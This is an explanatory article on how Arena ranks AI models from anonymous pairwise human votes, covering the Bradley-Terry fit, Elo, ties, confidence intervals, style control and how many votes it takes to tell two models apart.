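# Ranking AI models by pairwise human votes: how the method works, what it costs and how long it takes

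## What a pairwise vote is and how it became a public ranking of AI models

Pairwise human ranking evaluates AI models by asking people to compare them two at a time. A person sees two answers to the same prompt (the request typed into a chatbot) and picks the better one without knowing which models wrote them. A statistical procedure then turns many thousands of these choices into one score per model, and the scores into a ranked list, usually called a leaderboard. The best-known system of this kind is Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena. Most of the models on it are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. AI companies try out new models there before release and consult the rankings when deciding what to release, as their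 customers do when deciding what to buy.

### One battle

Suppose someone needs a polite email turning down a job offer. She types her request into Arena, which draws two models and sends the prompt to both. The two answers appear without the models' names. One might be three plain sentences, and the other a longer draft with a subject line and an offer to make the tone warmer. She votes for the answer she prefers, and the names appear only after that. Arena calls this comparison a battle. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the site draws new models for the next answer once she has voted, so a long chat can contain several battles between different pairs.

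*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' paper on their system, explains that they left the prompt box empty on purpose, reasoning that people given free use of good models for their own purposes would ask a wide range of questions, closer to ordinary use than a list drawn up by researchers. A user who cannot decide after the first pair of answers can keep talking to both models until one seems better. If neither does, the user can choose "tie" or "both are bad". Conversations in the January 2024 data averaged 1.3 turns and the average answer was 269 tokens, or roughly 200 English words, so most votes rested on a single question and two fairly short replies.

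### Which votes count

The ranking depends on hiding the models' names, because someone who knows that one answer comes from a famous company may well vote for the company. Under the rules in Arena's *FAQ*, a vote therefore counts toward the ranking only if the user cast it before the names appeared. In Side by Side mode, users choose two models by name and compare them. Arena keeps those votes for research but leaves them out of the leaderboard. In Direct mode, users chat with one model of their choice, so there is ordinarily nothing to vote on.

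Voters can often identify a model whose name is hidden by asking which company made it. Chiang and colleagues therefore searched conversations for the names of models and developers and discarded any that contained them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists further filters. Since September 2025 the company has removed votes from people whose voting pattern looks statistically abnormal, meaning that they seem to click without regard to the answers. It also removes duplicates, and the rare battles in which both answers came from the same model because two servers were offering it at once. None of these filters can detect a regular visitor who recognises a model by its writing style.

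In March 2026 Arena began converting 10% of direct chats into battles, so that a person in the middle of a conversation would get two anonymous answers to choose from. Since 12 May these votes have counted towards the ranking too. They raise the daily total considerably, and they come with longer and harder prompts, more of them about programming. They also brought two biases that Arena had not seen before. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same organisation as the one that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and subtracts them from the scores. The second bias means that a model's maker can affect votes even when the names are hidden, probably because an answer in the familiar style reads like a natural continuation.

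### Choosing instead of grading

Arena asks users to compare two answers rather than give each a mark out of ten. Chiang and colleagues point out that marks need a rubric, a shared set of marking rules, and that it is hard to get tens of thousands of strangers to follow one. Otherwise, two people might give the same answer a seven and a nine. A comparison needs no common scale because the same person reads both answers to the same prompt in one sitting. A harsh judge is harsh on both, so the harshness cancels out.

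A single vote carries very little information. It records which answer the voter preferred, but not by how much. A program that runs beats one that crashes by one vote, and a poem that somebody likes slightly more also beats its rival by one vote. Comparisons can show that people like one model better than another, but not that either is good enough for a given job. The "both are bad" button is the only way for voters to report that neither answer is good enough.

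The more common way to compare models is to give them a fixed list of questions with known right answers and score each model by the share it gets right. Benchmarks of this kind include MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Such tests are cheap, and anyone can repeat them, but they have two weaknesses. Models learn from enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, and once a test's questions and answers circulate there, they tend to end up in the training material. A high score may then partly reflect memorization. The tests also work only for questions that have a right answer, which excludes tasks like writing a polite email.

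Chiang and colleagues sort evaluations by whether the questions are fixed or fresh, and by whether an answer key or somebody's preference settles the score. Either kind of question can be paired with either kind of scoring. Weekly programming contests supply fresh problems with checkable solutions. AlpacaEval gives each model a fixed list of open-ended prompts and uses an AI model in place of a person to pick the better answer. Arena combines fresh questions with human preference. This makes memorising the test much harder, but the test can't be repeated exactly because nobody can bring the same crowd back to judge the same prompts. Nobody checks whether the answers are correct, either. The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026) notes that the votes show which answer people prefer, not which one is correct.

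### From paired comparison to a company

The technique dates from the 1920s, when the American psychologist Louis Thurstone used paired judgements to put things that have no physical unit, such as the seriousness of crimes, on a numerical scale. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula that Arena uses today, which gives each competitor one strength number and predicts win rates from the differences between those numbers. The Elo rating used in chess, which rises after a win and falls after a loss, is closely related. Chatbot Arena first published Elo ratings but later switched to Bradley and Terry's formula because it suits statistical estimation better.

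LMSYS, a research group with roots at Berkeley, opened the site in April 2023, and LMArena dates the first leaderboard to May of that year. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on about 50 models, and was receiving one to two thousand votes a day. English accounted for 77% of the conversations. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) announced the project's move to its own website in September 2024, with the stated aim of giving it more independence. By April 2025 the project had collected more than three million votes on more than 400 models.

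Around the same time, the founders turned the project into a company. Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* quotes their promise that the leaderboard would never be biased for or against any provider. That promise has mattered more since September 2025, when the company began selling evaluations to AI developers, including some whose models it ranks. On 28 January 2026 it dropped the "LM" (for "language model") from its name and became Arena, saying it had outgrown language models. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports a valuation of $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January.

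The platform's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, gave its most recent overall totals in *$100M in eight months* in June 2026. It had more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. A single leaderboard uses far fewer votes. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes. Votes on images, video and web pages count towards other leaderboards, and votes from Side by Side don't count towards any.

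The top scores on that text leaderboard were close. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527, seven points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was fifteenth with 1,493. On Arena's scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the battles that end with a winner. A lead of 34 points corresponds to about 55%, so the first-place model would be expected to lose about 45% of such battles against the fifteenth.

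### Other arenas

Arena now applies the method beyond chat. It has separate leaderboards for making and editing images, for video, for websites that models build, for answers that draw on a web search and for questions about uploaded documents. The video contest used to run on Discord, a group-chat service, where bystanders could vote on clips that someone else had requested. Since it moved to the main site, only the person who wrote the prompt votes, and that person knows what the clip was supposed to show. Agent Arena, added in June 2026, covers models that carry out long tasks with software tools. It departs from pure pairwise voting because Arena scores these models partly on what users do, such as whether they download the finished file or ask for another try. In speech arenas, which other organisations run, people listen to two synthetic voices reading the same text and choose between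 them.

The French government runs an arena too. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the service, which opened in October 2024 because human preference data in French was scarce. Its first version reused Chatbot Arena's code, and battles work in much the same way, but users can also react to single messages, and they see an estimate of the energy the answers consumed along with the models' names. By February 2026 it had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes on 104 models, with about 89% of the material in French. It has published a ranking since November 2025 and is expanding to other languages, starting with Danish. Schools and universities use it heavily, and science, technology and education make up about a third of the topics. *compar:IA* calls its leaderboard positions indicative, not definitive, because voters are self-selected and a different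 group with different questions could produce a different order. The same caution applies to Arena, despite its size. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, has built a rival called SEAL Showdown to address this problem, with separate rankings by language, region and profession.

Developers also collect comparisons in-house, mostly to train their models on the results, and did so before Chatbot Arena existed. In figures that Chiang and colleagues assembled, a preference dataset from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, held 338,704 conversations from 143 people, or more than 2,000 each. Chatbot Arena's 243,329 conversations came from 90,051 people, fewer than three each. A developer can brief a panel of 143 people, check their work and bring them back later, which it can't do with a crowd of 90,000. But the larger crowd's results depend much less on any one person's tastes.

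### What a developer wants from the votes

A developer usually has more than one model to judge. During training, engineers save the model at intervals, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Before a release, they may also prepare several candidate versions, called variants, that differ, for example, in the last stage of training. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* allows companies to enter several variants of an unreleased model, each under its own anonymous label, and receive the results privately. At least one of the two models in every battle must be publicly available. Even after voting, users see only a codename for the unreleased model. "Nano-banana", for example, turned out in August 2025 to be Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. People disagree about whether this private testing is fair to everyone else on the leaderboard.

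A team comparing a few model variants on a deadline needs to know three things about the ranking. The first is what a lead in votes measures when nobody has checked the answers. The second is how many votes, days and dollars it takes before a lead of a few points is unlikely to be luck. The third and hardest is whether votes can guide a model that is still being built, since the next checkpoint may be ready before the results for the last one are in.

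## How votes become scores and ranks

Arena works out how two models compare partly from the opponents they have in common. Ranking models by the share of battles each one wins would be unfair, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look better than an equally good one that met strong opponents. Win share would be fair if every model met every other equally often, as teams do in a football league, but that isn't practical on Arena. The 427 models on the November 2026 text leaderboard form 90,951 pairs, which leaves an average of about 100 votes per pair, and many pairs have never met because one model was retired before the other was added.

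### One strength number per model

The Bradley-Terry model does this through the difference between two models' strengths. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If the two models have equal strengths, each has a 50% chance of winning. As A's strength rises above B's, A's chance rises towards 100%, quickly at first and then more slowly. The difference a − b is the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning. A model that wins 60 battles for every 40 it loses has odds of 1.5, and the logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.405, so its strength is higher than its opponent's by that amount.

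Arena converts strengths such as 0.405 to a scale borrowed from chess, which is easier to read. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the platform, gives the conversion as 1,000 plus the strength times 400 / ln 10. That factor is about 174 points per unit of log-odds, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

| Lead in points | Expected share of battles won |
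|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 20 | 52.9% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

These shares assume that every battle has a winner. The 1,000 in the conversion is arbitrary because predictions depend only on the differences between scores. A score of 1,500 therefore means nothing by itself, and the difference between scores from two leaderboards is meaningless.

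Nobody can observe a strength directly. The computer looks for the set of strengths that makes the actual votes as probable as possible, a procedure called maximum likelihood. For any candidate set, the formula gives each vote a probability p that the first model in the pair would win. If y is 1 when that model did win and 0 when it lost, the vote adds

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

to a running total. An expected result adds little and an upset adds a lot. The best strengths are those with the smallest total. Statisticians know the calculation as logistic regression, and it is standard enough that a laptop can do it.

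### Three models and 300 votes

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A beats C in 70 of 100. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points, so the first two results imply that A leads C by about 141 points. But A's 70% win rate against C corresponds to a lead of about 147. The gaps from A to B and from B to C determine the gap from A to C, so no set of strengths matches all three results exactly, and the best fit is a compromise.

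At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A won 130 of its 200 battles. B won exactly half of its battles and sits midway between the others, so if A is x above B, then C is x below, and x has to satisfy

100 / (1 + e^(−x)) + 100 / (1 + e^(−2x)) = 130

The solution is x = 0.417, or about 72 points. With A 72 points above B and C 72 points below B, the formula predicts that A beats B 60.3% of the time (the actual figure was 60%) and beats C 69.7% of the time (the actual figure was 70%). The 300 votes are about 200,000 times more probable with these strengths than with three equal strengths.

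The fit works well here because the three results nearly agree. When results are this consistent, the method can also predict battles that haven't taken place. If A and C had never met, the estimate from the other 200 votes would still have been a 69.2% chance of A beating C.

### When preferences run in a circle

Suppose A still beats B 60 times in 100 and B still beats C 60 times in 100, but C instead beats A 60 times in 100. Each model has then won 100 of its 200 battles, so the fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which is wrong by ten percentage points each time. Even with a million votes for each pair, the same win rates would produce equal scores, although the confidence intervals around them would be very narrow.

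Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter ranks the models consistently. For example, programmers might prefer A to B to C, novelists B to C to A, and students C to A to B. If the groups are equally large, two-thirds of the voters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

When each model gets a single score, a model that beats every rival can also fail to rank first. Suppose A wins 51 of 100 battles against each of B and C, while B beats C 90 times in 100. B has 139 wins in total to A's 102, and the fit puts B about 93 points ahead. It predicts that B would win 63% of its battles with A, although A won 51% of them. Whether that is a mistake depends on the ranking's purpose. Someone choosing between A and B should pick A, but B has the better average against the whole field.

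### Why the platform gave up Elo

The Elo ratings on the first Chatbot Arena leaderboards used the same curve but processed the votes one at a time. After each battle, points moved from the loser to the winner. The number of points was a step size, K, multiplied by one minus the winner's predicted chance of winning, so a model gained more from an unexpected win than from an expected one.

The order of the votes therefore mattered. With K set to 32, a model that starts level with its rival finishes about 1.5 points below where it started if it wins once and then loses once, and about 1.5 points above if it loses first. A large K makes ratings change sharply with the latest votes, while a small K makes a strong new model rise slowly.

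Elo's dependence on the order of games is acceptable in chess because players improve and decline, so old games should count less, and because a federation can update two players' ratings without using everyone else's results. When Chiang and colleagues explained their switch to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, they noted that neither reason applied to them, since they had the full record of votes and most of the models didn't change. To reduce the effect of order, they had been shuffling the votes into 1,000 random sequences and combining the resulting Elo scores, which gave stable ratings but needlessly wide confidence intervals. Bradley-Terry produced almost the same ranking with better intervals.

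After the switch, the scores could no longer follow a model that changes, because the fit treats old and new votes alike. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe a sequential score's constant movement as both its benefit and its drawback, since it lets the score adapt when conditions shift but keeps it from reaching a fixed value.

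Companies change the models behind their services, sometimes without notice. The platform had been pooling votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them for the new fit, the March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. Users may have preferred the older version, but the voters may also have changed over the summer, and the March version had been retired before several newer opponents arrived. Chiang and colleagues brought it back and collected 1,000 new votes, in which it still did well. Returning an old model to battles is the most direct way to check whether its score is out of date, but it's possible only while someone still runs the model.

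### Correcting for uneven sampling

Arena shows new and leading models more often than others. If the Bradley-Terry formula were exactly right, this would affect only the precision of the scores, because the results for every pair would reflect the same underlying strengths. When the results for different pairs are inconsistent, the scores also depend on how often each pair meets. In the circular example, suppose A and B meet 1,000 times instead of 100, with A still winning 60%. An ordinary fit now puts A about 60 points above B, with C halfway between, although the models themselves haven't changed.

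The remedy is to divide each vote's contribution by the probability of drawing that pair of models. Each vote on a pair drawn ten times as often then counts one-tenth as much, and the three models are level again. Chiang and colleagues aim to recover the scores that would result if every pair met equally often.

Arena introduced an improved version of this weighting in July 2025. It warned in its changelog that confidence intervals would widen and more models would tie, especially on leaderboards with few votes. This happens because a handful of votes on a rare pair can be weighted to count as hundreds, so a couple of unusual votes can move a score.

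Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, promises that scores stay unbiased however the company sets the sampling. This holds for pairs of models that voters have compared, provided the votes come from similar users and prompts. Weighting can't supply results for pairs that voters have never compared, or show how a model retired last year would have scored on this year's questions.

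Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* describes a University of Michigan study that tested four ranking methods on two collections of votes, one of them from Chatbot Arena. The researchers ranked models using part of each collection and checked how well the rankings matched the remaining votes. Bradley-Terry was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, and otherwise it could score a new model too high. Glicko, a relative of Elo used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results on uneven data. Elo's results depended heavily on its settings, which Bradley-Terry doesn't have. Reweighting stops the most frequently compared pairs from dominating the scores, but a new model still has few votes, so it is very important to publish its score with an interval.

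### Ties

The Bradley-Terry formula does not account for ties. In 2023, the platform counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. Suppose A wins 40 battles, B wins 20, and 40 end in ties. Counting the ties as halves gives A 60 wins out of 100, a lead of about 70 points. Leaving them out gives A 40 wins out of 60, a lead of about 120 points. When ties are common, a model with a given lead has therefore won a larger share of its decided battles than the table above shows.

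Ties are common on Arena. Ameli and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, analysed 1.37 million comparisons from the platform, of which 20.4% were ties. They tested formulas that treat a tie as a third possible result. One of these, which the statisticians Rao and Kupper proposed in the 1960s, adds a threshold t:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a + t))

The formula for B is the same with a and b swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. A voter names a winner only when one answer seems better by more than the threshold. In Davidson's alternative, ties are most likely between models of equal strength, and the ratio of wins to losses depends only on the models' strengths. On the votes above, Rao and Kupper's formula gives A a lead of about 85 points and Davidson's gives 120.

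Ameli and colleagues add a threshold that differs from pair to pair. Two models that write similarly may tie often, while two equally strong models that write differently may divide voters sharply. A separate threshold for every pair would require far too many numbers, so they calculate each threshold from a few numbers for each model. This describes the votes considerably better but barely changes the top of the ranking. Counting a tie as half a win for each model is probably good enough for someone who wants only the order, but it isn't for someone who wants to know how often users will prefer the new version.

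Even the better formulas treat all ties the same. A voter may choose a tie because the two models are equally good or because the question was so easy that any model would have answered it well. The second kind of tie gives almost no information about the models' relative strength.

### How wide the intervals are

The scores would have been slightly different if another set of visitors had come to the site that month, and the confidence interval estimates by how much. Until July 2025 the live leaderboard got its intervals by bootstrapping. The computer drew votes at random from the record, allowing repeats, until it had a new set of the same size, and then refitted the scores. It repeated this many times, and the spread of the results gave the interval.

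Arena now uses a formula that gives nearly identical intervals at a fraction of the computing cost. Statisticians call it the sandwich estimator because of its shape:

V = H⁻¹ G H⁻¹

H measures how sharply the fit worsens as the scores move away from their best values. The sharper the drop, the more precisely the votes determine the scores. G measures how much individual votes differ in the direction and strength of their effect on the scores. The result, V, contains the variance of each score. If the Bradley-Terry formula were exactly true and all votes had equal weight, G and H would be the same, and one of them would be enough. The sandwich formula doesn't require these conditions, because it uses the scatter measured in the votes themselves, including the extra scatter from giving some votes more weight.

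LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announced the release of the leaderboard's code, includes an example fit in which OpenAI's o3 has a score of 1,079.4 and a variance of 11.09. The square root of the variance is 3.33 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times that, or 6.5 points, on either side of the score, from 1,072.9 to 1,085.9.

The sandwich formula remains valid when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, but it only gives the uncertainty in the best summary of the votes that uses one score per model, even if that summary is poor. In the circular example, the intervals would correctly surround three equal scores, but they wouldn't show that most people prefer A to B.

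### From intervals to rank spread

Arena publishes a raw rank, which is a model's place in the list of scores, and a rank spread, which gives the best and worst places the model could hold. Arena computes the best place as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's. The worst place is one plus the number of other models whose interval has an upper end above the lower end of this model's.

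The table applies the rule to five models from the Arena-Rank example, as though there were no others.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1,079.4 | 1,072.9–1,085.9 | 1 | 1–4 |
| ChatGPT-4o (March 2025) | 1,078.1 | 1,071.3–1,084.9 | 2 | 1–4 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 1,074.5 | 1,067.2–1,081.8 | 3 | 1–5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (experimental) | 1,067.2 | 1,059.4–1,075.0 | 4 | 1–5 |
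| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,061.3 | 1,055.3–1,067.2 | 5 | 3–5 |

Four of the five models could be first. DeepSeek R1 could be last only because its interval overlaps Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.03 points, so a few more votes could change its rank spread. The 2024 paper's method reported only each model's best possible rank. Here, it would have put four models in joint first place without showing how low each might rank.

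Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can happen even when their score intervals don't. The spreads of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both include third and fourth place, but o3's entire interval lies above Flash's. Two models' scores can also differ significantly when their intervals overlap. For example, o3 leads Llama 4 Maverick by 12.2 points. If their errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is 5.2 points, so the lead is 2.3 standard errors and would pass the usual test for statistical significance. A developer comparing two particular variants should therefore test the difference between them directly and ignore the rank spreads.

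Each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true score, so on a board of 427 models about 21 intervals should miss. Chiang and colleagues proposed a joint region that covers all the scores at once with 95% confidence, but this makes the ranges wider.

### Style control as extra terms

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or has more headings. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, described a way to estimate this effect and remove it. They give style its own strength in the regression, as though it were another contestant:

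log-odds that A wins = a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

The four z terms compare the two answers' length and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The g terms are weights, which the computer estimates, along with the strengths, from the votes. For length, z starts as the difference between the two answers divided by their sum. Twenty extra tokens therefore give a value of 0.02 on a 500-token answer, where readers will hardly notice them, and 0.33 on a 20-token answer, where readers will easily notice them. A final step puts the four features on the same scale so that their weights can be compared.

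The regression can separate a model's strength from its style because each model's style varies from answer to answer. A usually wordy model sometimes gives the shorter answer. If it wins less often then, the regression attributes part of its success to length and lowers its estimated strength. When both answers match on all four features, every z is zero and the predicted result depends only on a − b. A style-controlled score estimates how a model would do against a rival whose answers matched its own on those features.

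The same device handles other distortions. The corrections for the two biases in votes from direct chats are two more terms of this kind.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method's main weakness is that they didn't control how the answers were written. A model that explains its reasoning step by step produces a longer and better answer. Because length and winning then go together, the regression may credit length with some of what the explanation earned, and a careful model can lose points it deserves. They hoped to settle such cases with randomised trials. The method also assumes that style has the same effect throughout a leaderboard. In August 2025, Arena noticed that voters respond to style differently when answers draw on a web search, and it switched its search leaderboard back to ordinary scores while it studied the difference.

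### What happens when a model retires

The fit combines votes from different months as if nothing had changed in between. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of a change by simulating 2,000 battles between four models on two kinds of task. Most prompts in the first 1,000 battles came from task 1, and the mix moved towards task 2 in the second 1,000. The models' abilities differed sharply between the tasks. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on task 1 but only 20% on task 2, and model C beat D 70% of the time on task 1 but only 10% on task 2.

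In one version, all four models stayed in the comparison until the end. In the other, D was retired after the first 1,000 battles, which changed the order of the remaining models. A and D ended up lower than in the first version, and B and C ended up higher.

D fell because it left before its best task became common. B and C gained because their early wins over D stayed in the record, and D was no longer being compared with them when task 2, where it could have beaten them, became common. A lost because its wins over D, on both tasks, earned less credit once D looked like a weak model. Reweighting doesn't prevent this and may make it worse, because votes on a pair that is no longer matched become rare and so gain weight.

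The simulation's win rates, which swing from 90% to 20%, are extreme, and it doesn't show how much retiring models affects real Arena scores. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. But Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles in the spring of 2025, although the official list of retired models contained only 47.

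Arena keeps battles against retired models in the calculation because they provide information about the remaining models and make the scores less noisy. This reasoning holds as long as the questions and voters stay much the same, but battles from direct chats have already changed the mix of prompts on Arena. An alternative is to drop old votes, as Arena did in July 2026 when it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards. Recent votes reflect current conditions better, but there are fewer of them, so the intervals are wider.

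### Keeping the models connected

The fit also needs a chain of battles linking every model to every other. If one group of models never meets another, the votes can rank models within each group but can't show which group is better. A similar problem arises if one group wins every battle against the other. For example, a newcomer that wins its first ten battles has no finite best score, because a higher score always fits the votes slightly better. Singh and colleagues explain that however the models are divided into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a standard fix, a small penalty on extreme strengths that keeps the answer finite and unique. But the penalty then determines part of the result that the votes leave open.

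Rankings can also be wrong when too few pairs of models meet. In a second simulation, Singh and colleagues gave seven models known strengths between 1,000 and 1,450 and again ran 2,000 battles. When all pairs could meet, the fitted scores put the models in the true order. When each model met only a few others, four of the seven were ranked in the wrong places. They argue that frequently retiring models could break up Arena's network of comparisons in this way, though they don't show that it has.

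Scores may be a weak basis for a developer to compare its own unreleased variants. Every battle includes a public model, so two unreleased variants from the same company never face each other, and their scores come entirely from battles with other models. If variant 1 does well against models with terse answers and variant 2 against models with chatty ones, the gap between their scores depends as much on the available opponents as on the variants.

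### Rankings without a single scale

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the single scale with a method from voting theory. A maximal lottery gives each model a probability instead of a score, chosen so that a model drawn at random from the lottery wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent. Such a lottery always exists. If one model beats every other head to head, it gets a probability of 1. In the circular example, each model gets a third. The models with some chance of being drawn form a top group, and the method does not rank models within that group or below it.

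Maximal lotteries also avoid another weakness of Bradley-Terry, its sensitivity to near-copies. If an exact copy of C joins the circular example, with 100 battles for every pair, B has two opponents that it usually beats, and A has two that usually beat it. Bradley-Terry then ranks B first and A last, instead of tying all three. In a maximal lottery, C and its copy would share C's one-third probability and nothing else would change. This is useful on a site where companies enter several variants of one model.

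But maximal lotteries can be unstable. Khalaf and colleagues give an example in which English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3, while Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, with every majority at 80%. If 51% of the voters are English speakers, model 1 gets all the probability. If 49% are, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and each gets almost half the probability. A Bradley-Terry fit would hardly change and would still rank model 3 last.

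They propose a robust lottery, which chooses the probabilities that do best for the worst-served group of users. They divided LMArena votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 and had a much higher win rate in the worst-served group.

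A company that can send different users to different models could use such a lottery directly. It is less helpful to a team that must release one variant, or that wants to know how much this month's checkpoint improves on last month's, because a lottery has no scale for measuring progress. It also needs more complete data, because Khalaf and colleagues treat two models that have never been compared as evenly matched, while Bradley-Terry would estimate the result from common opponents. That matters little for a dozen frequently compared models, but it would be a serious handicap for a new model that has been compared with only a few of the 427.

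## How many votes it takes to tell two models apart

When two models are nearly equal in strength, each wins about half the votes, so a vote between them is close to a coin toss. Even a thousand tosses are too few to reliably distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time. A developer can estimate in advance how many votes it needs, using only the size of the lead it wants to detect.

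### From votes to points

Take two models that meet directly in n battles, leaving out ties. The first wins a share p of them. With a different set of voters the share would have come out slightly higher or lower, typically by

√(p(1 − p) / n)

When two models are evenly matched, the standard error of each model's share of the votes is 0.5/√n, where n is the number of votes. After 100 votes that is five percentage points, so two equal models will often produce a result like 55 to 45.

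Near an even split, each extra percentage point of wins corresponds to about 7 points of lead on Arena's scale. (The exact slope is 400/ln 10 divided by p(1 − p), or 174/0.25, which makes 695 points per unit of p.) A 95% margin extends 1.96 standard errors to either side:

1.96 × 695 × 0.5/√n ≈ 681/√n

After 100 votes, the margin of error is 68 points, more than the gap between first and fiftieth place on the text leaderboard Arena published in mid-November 2026.

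By the formula, the margin shrinks to the size of a given gap after (681/gap)² votes. The last column of the table uses a stricter and more useful target.

| True gap in points | Better model's win rate | Decided votes for a 95% margin equal to the gap | Decided votes for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 | 390 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,160 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 |
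| 5 | 50.7% | 18,500 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 116,000 | 237,000 |

Halving the gap between two models' ratings quadruples the number of votes needed to tell them apart. A group of colleagues could cast enough votes in an afternoon to establish a 50-point lead, but a 2-point lead takes more than 600 times as many.

These counts exclude ties, which made up nearly a quarter of the votes for Arena's leading models in November, so collecting 18,500 decided votes takes about 24,000 battles. Counting each tie as half a win for both models doesn't reduce the number of battles needed, because it narrows the margins of error but also pulls the scores together by enough to cancel the benefit.

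### An 80% chance of noticing

With 18,500 votes, the test would detect a true gap of 5 points only about half the time. The measured gap must be above 5 to exceed the margin, and it will fall below 5 about as often as above it.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference, and statisticians usually ask for at least 80%. To reach 80%, the true gap must be at least 2.80 standard errors, which is the 1.96 in the margin plus another 0.84 so that only one result in five falls short of the margin. With n votes, one standard error is about 347/√n points, so a 5-point gap needs (2.80 × 347/5)² votes, or about 38,000. Reaching 90% power takes about 51,000.

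A test with too few votes is likely to either miss a real gap between two models or overestimate it. Suppose a team stops at 4,600 votes, where the margin of error is 10 points, and the true gap is 5. The team has about one chance in six of getting a significant result, and any such result must show a gap of at least 10 points, twice the real one. A non-significant result does not show that the models are equal, because with 4,600 votes it is the most likely outcome for any gap much below 10 points.

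Checking the tally every day and stopping once the lead looks significant raises the chance of a false positive. With five evenly spaced checks, two identical models will show a "significant" difference at some point about 14% of the time, rather than the nominal 5%.

A team that has to ship one of two variants may not need this much certainty. With 4,600 votes and a true gap of 5 points, the better variant will be ahead about 84% of the time, and if the team picks the wrong one, it loses only 5 points. The strict standard matters more to a developer that improves a model in small steps. Ten changes worth 2 points each add up to 20 points, and comparing the first version with the last would probably reveal that gap with 2,400 votes. Testing each change separately with the same confidence would take 237,000 votes per change.

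### Checking the formula against the leaderboard

The same formula should roughly predict the margin on a model's published score, with n as the number of decided votes that involve the model. This assumes that its opponents are about as strong as it is and that their scores are exact. Arena also publishes its text table with ties left out, which allows a direct check. The published figures below come from the mid-November version of that table.

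| Model | Decided votes | Margin by formula | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3,309 | ±11.8 | ±13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15,792 | ±5.4 | ±7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 64,350 | ±2.7 | ±4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 133,332 | ±1.9 | ±5 |

The formula is nearly right for Gemini 4 Carbon, which was new and had few votes, but it increasingly overestimates precision further down the list. Claude Opus 4.6's score is as precise as roughly 29,000 ideal votes would make it, but the model collected more than twice that many.

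Several things increase the number of votes needed in practice. Votes between unevenly matched models carry less information because the result is easier to predict. A vote between models 200 points apart is worth about three-quarters of a vote between equals, and at 400 points it is worth about a third. The weights that correct for uneven sampling also reduce precision. If one vote in ten counts ten times as much as the others, the set is only as precise as one a third its size with equal weights. Style control adds more quantities to estimate from the same data.

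The opponents' scores are uncertain too, and that part of the error doesn't shrink when a model gets more votes of its own. This is probably why the formula is least accurate for the models with the most votes. Claude 3 Opus dates from early 2024, and most of its votes presumably come from comparisons with models of that time, so its position among today's models depends on relatively few comparisons linking the two groups.

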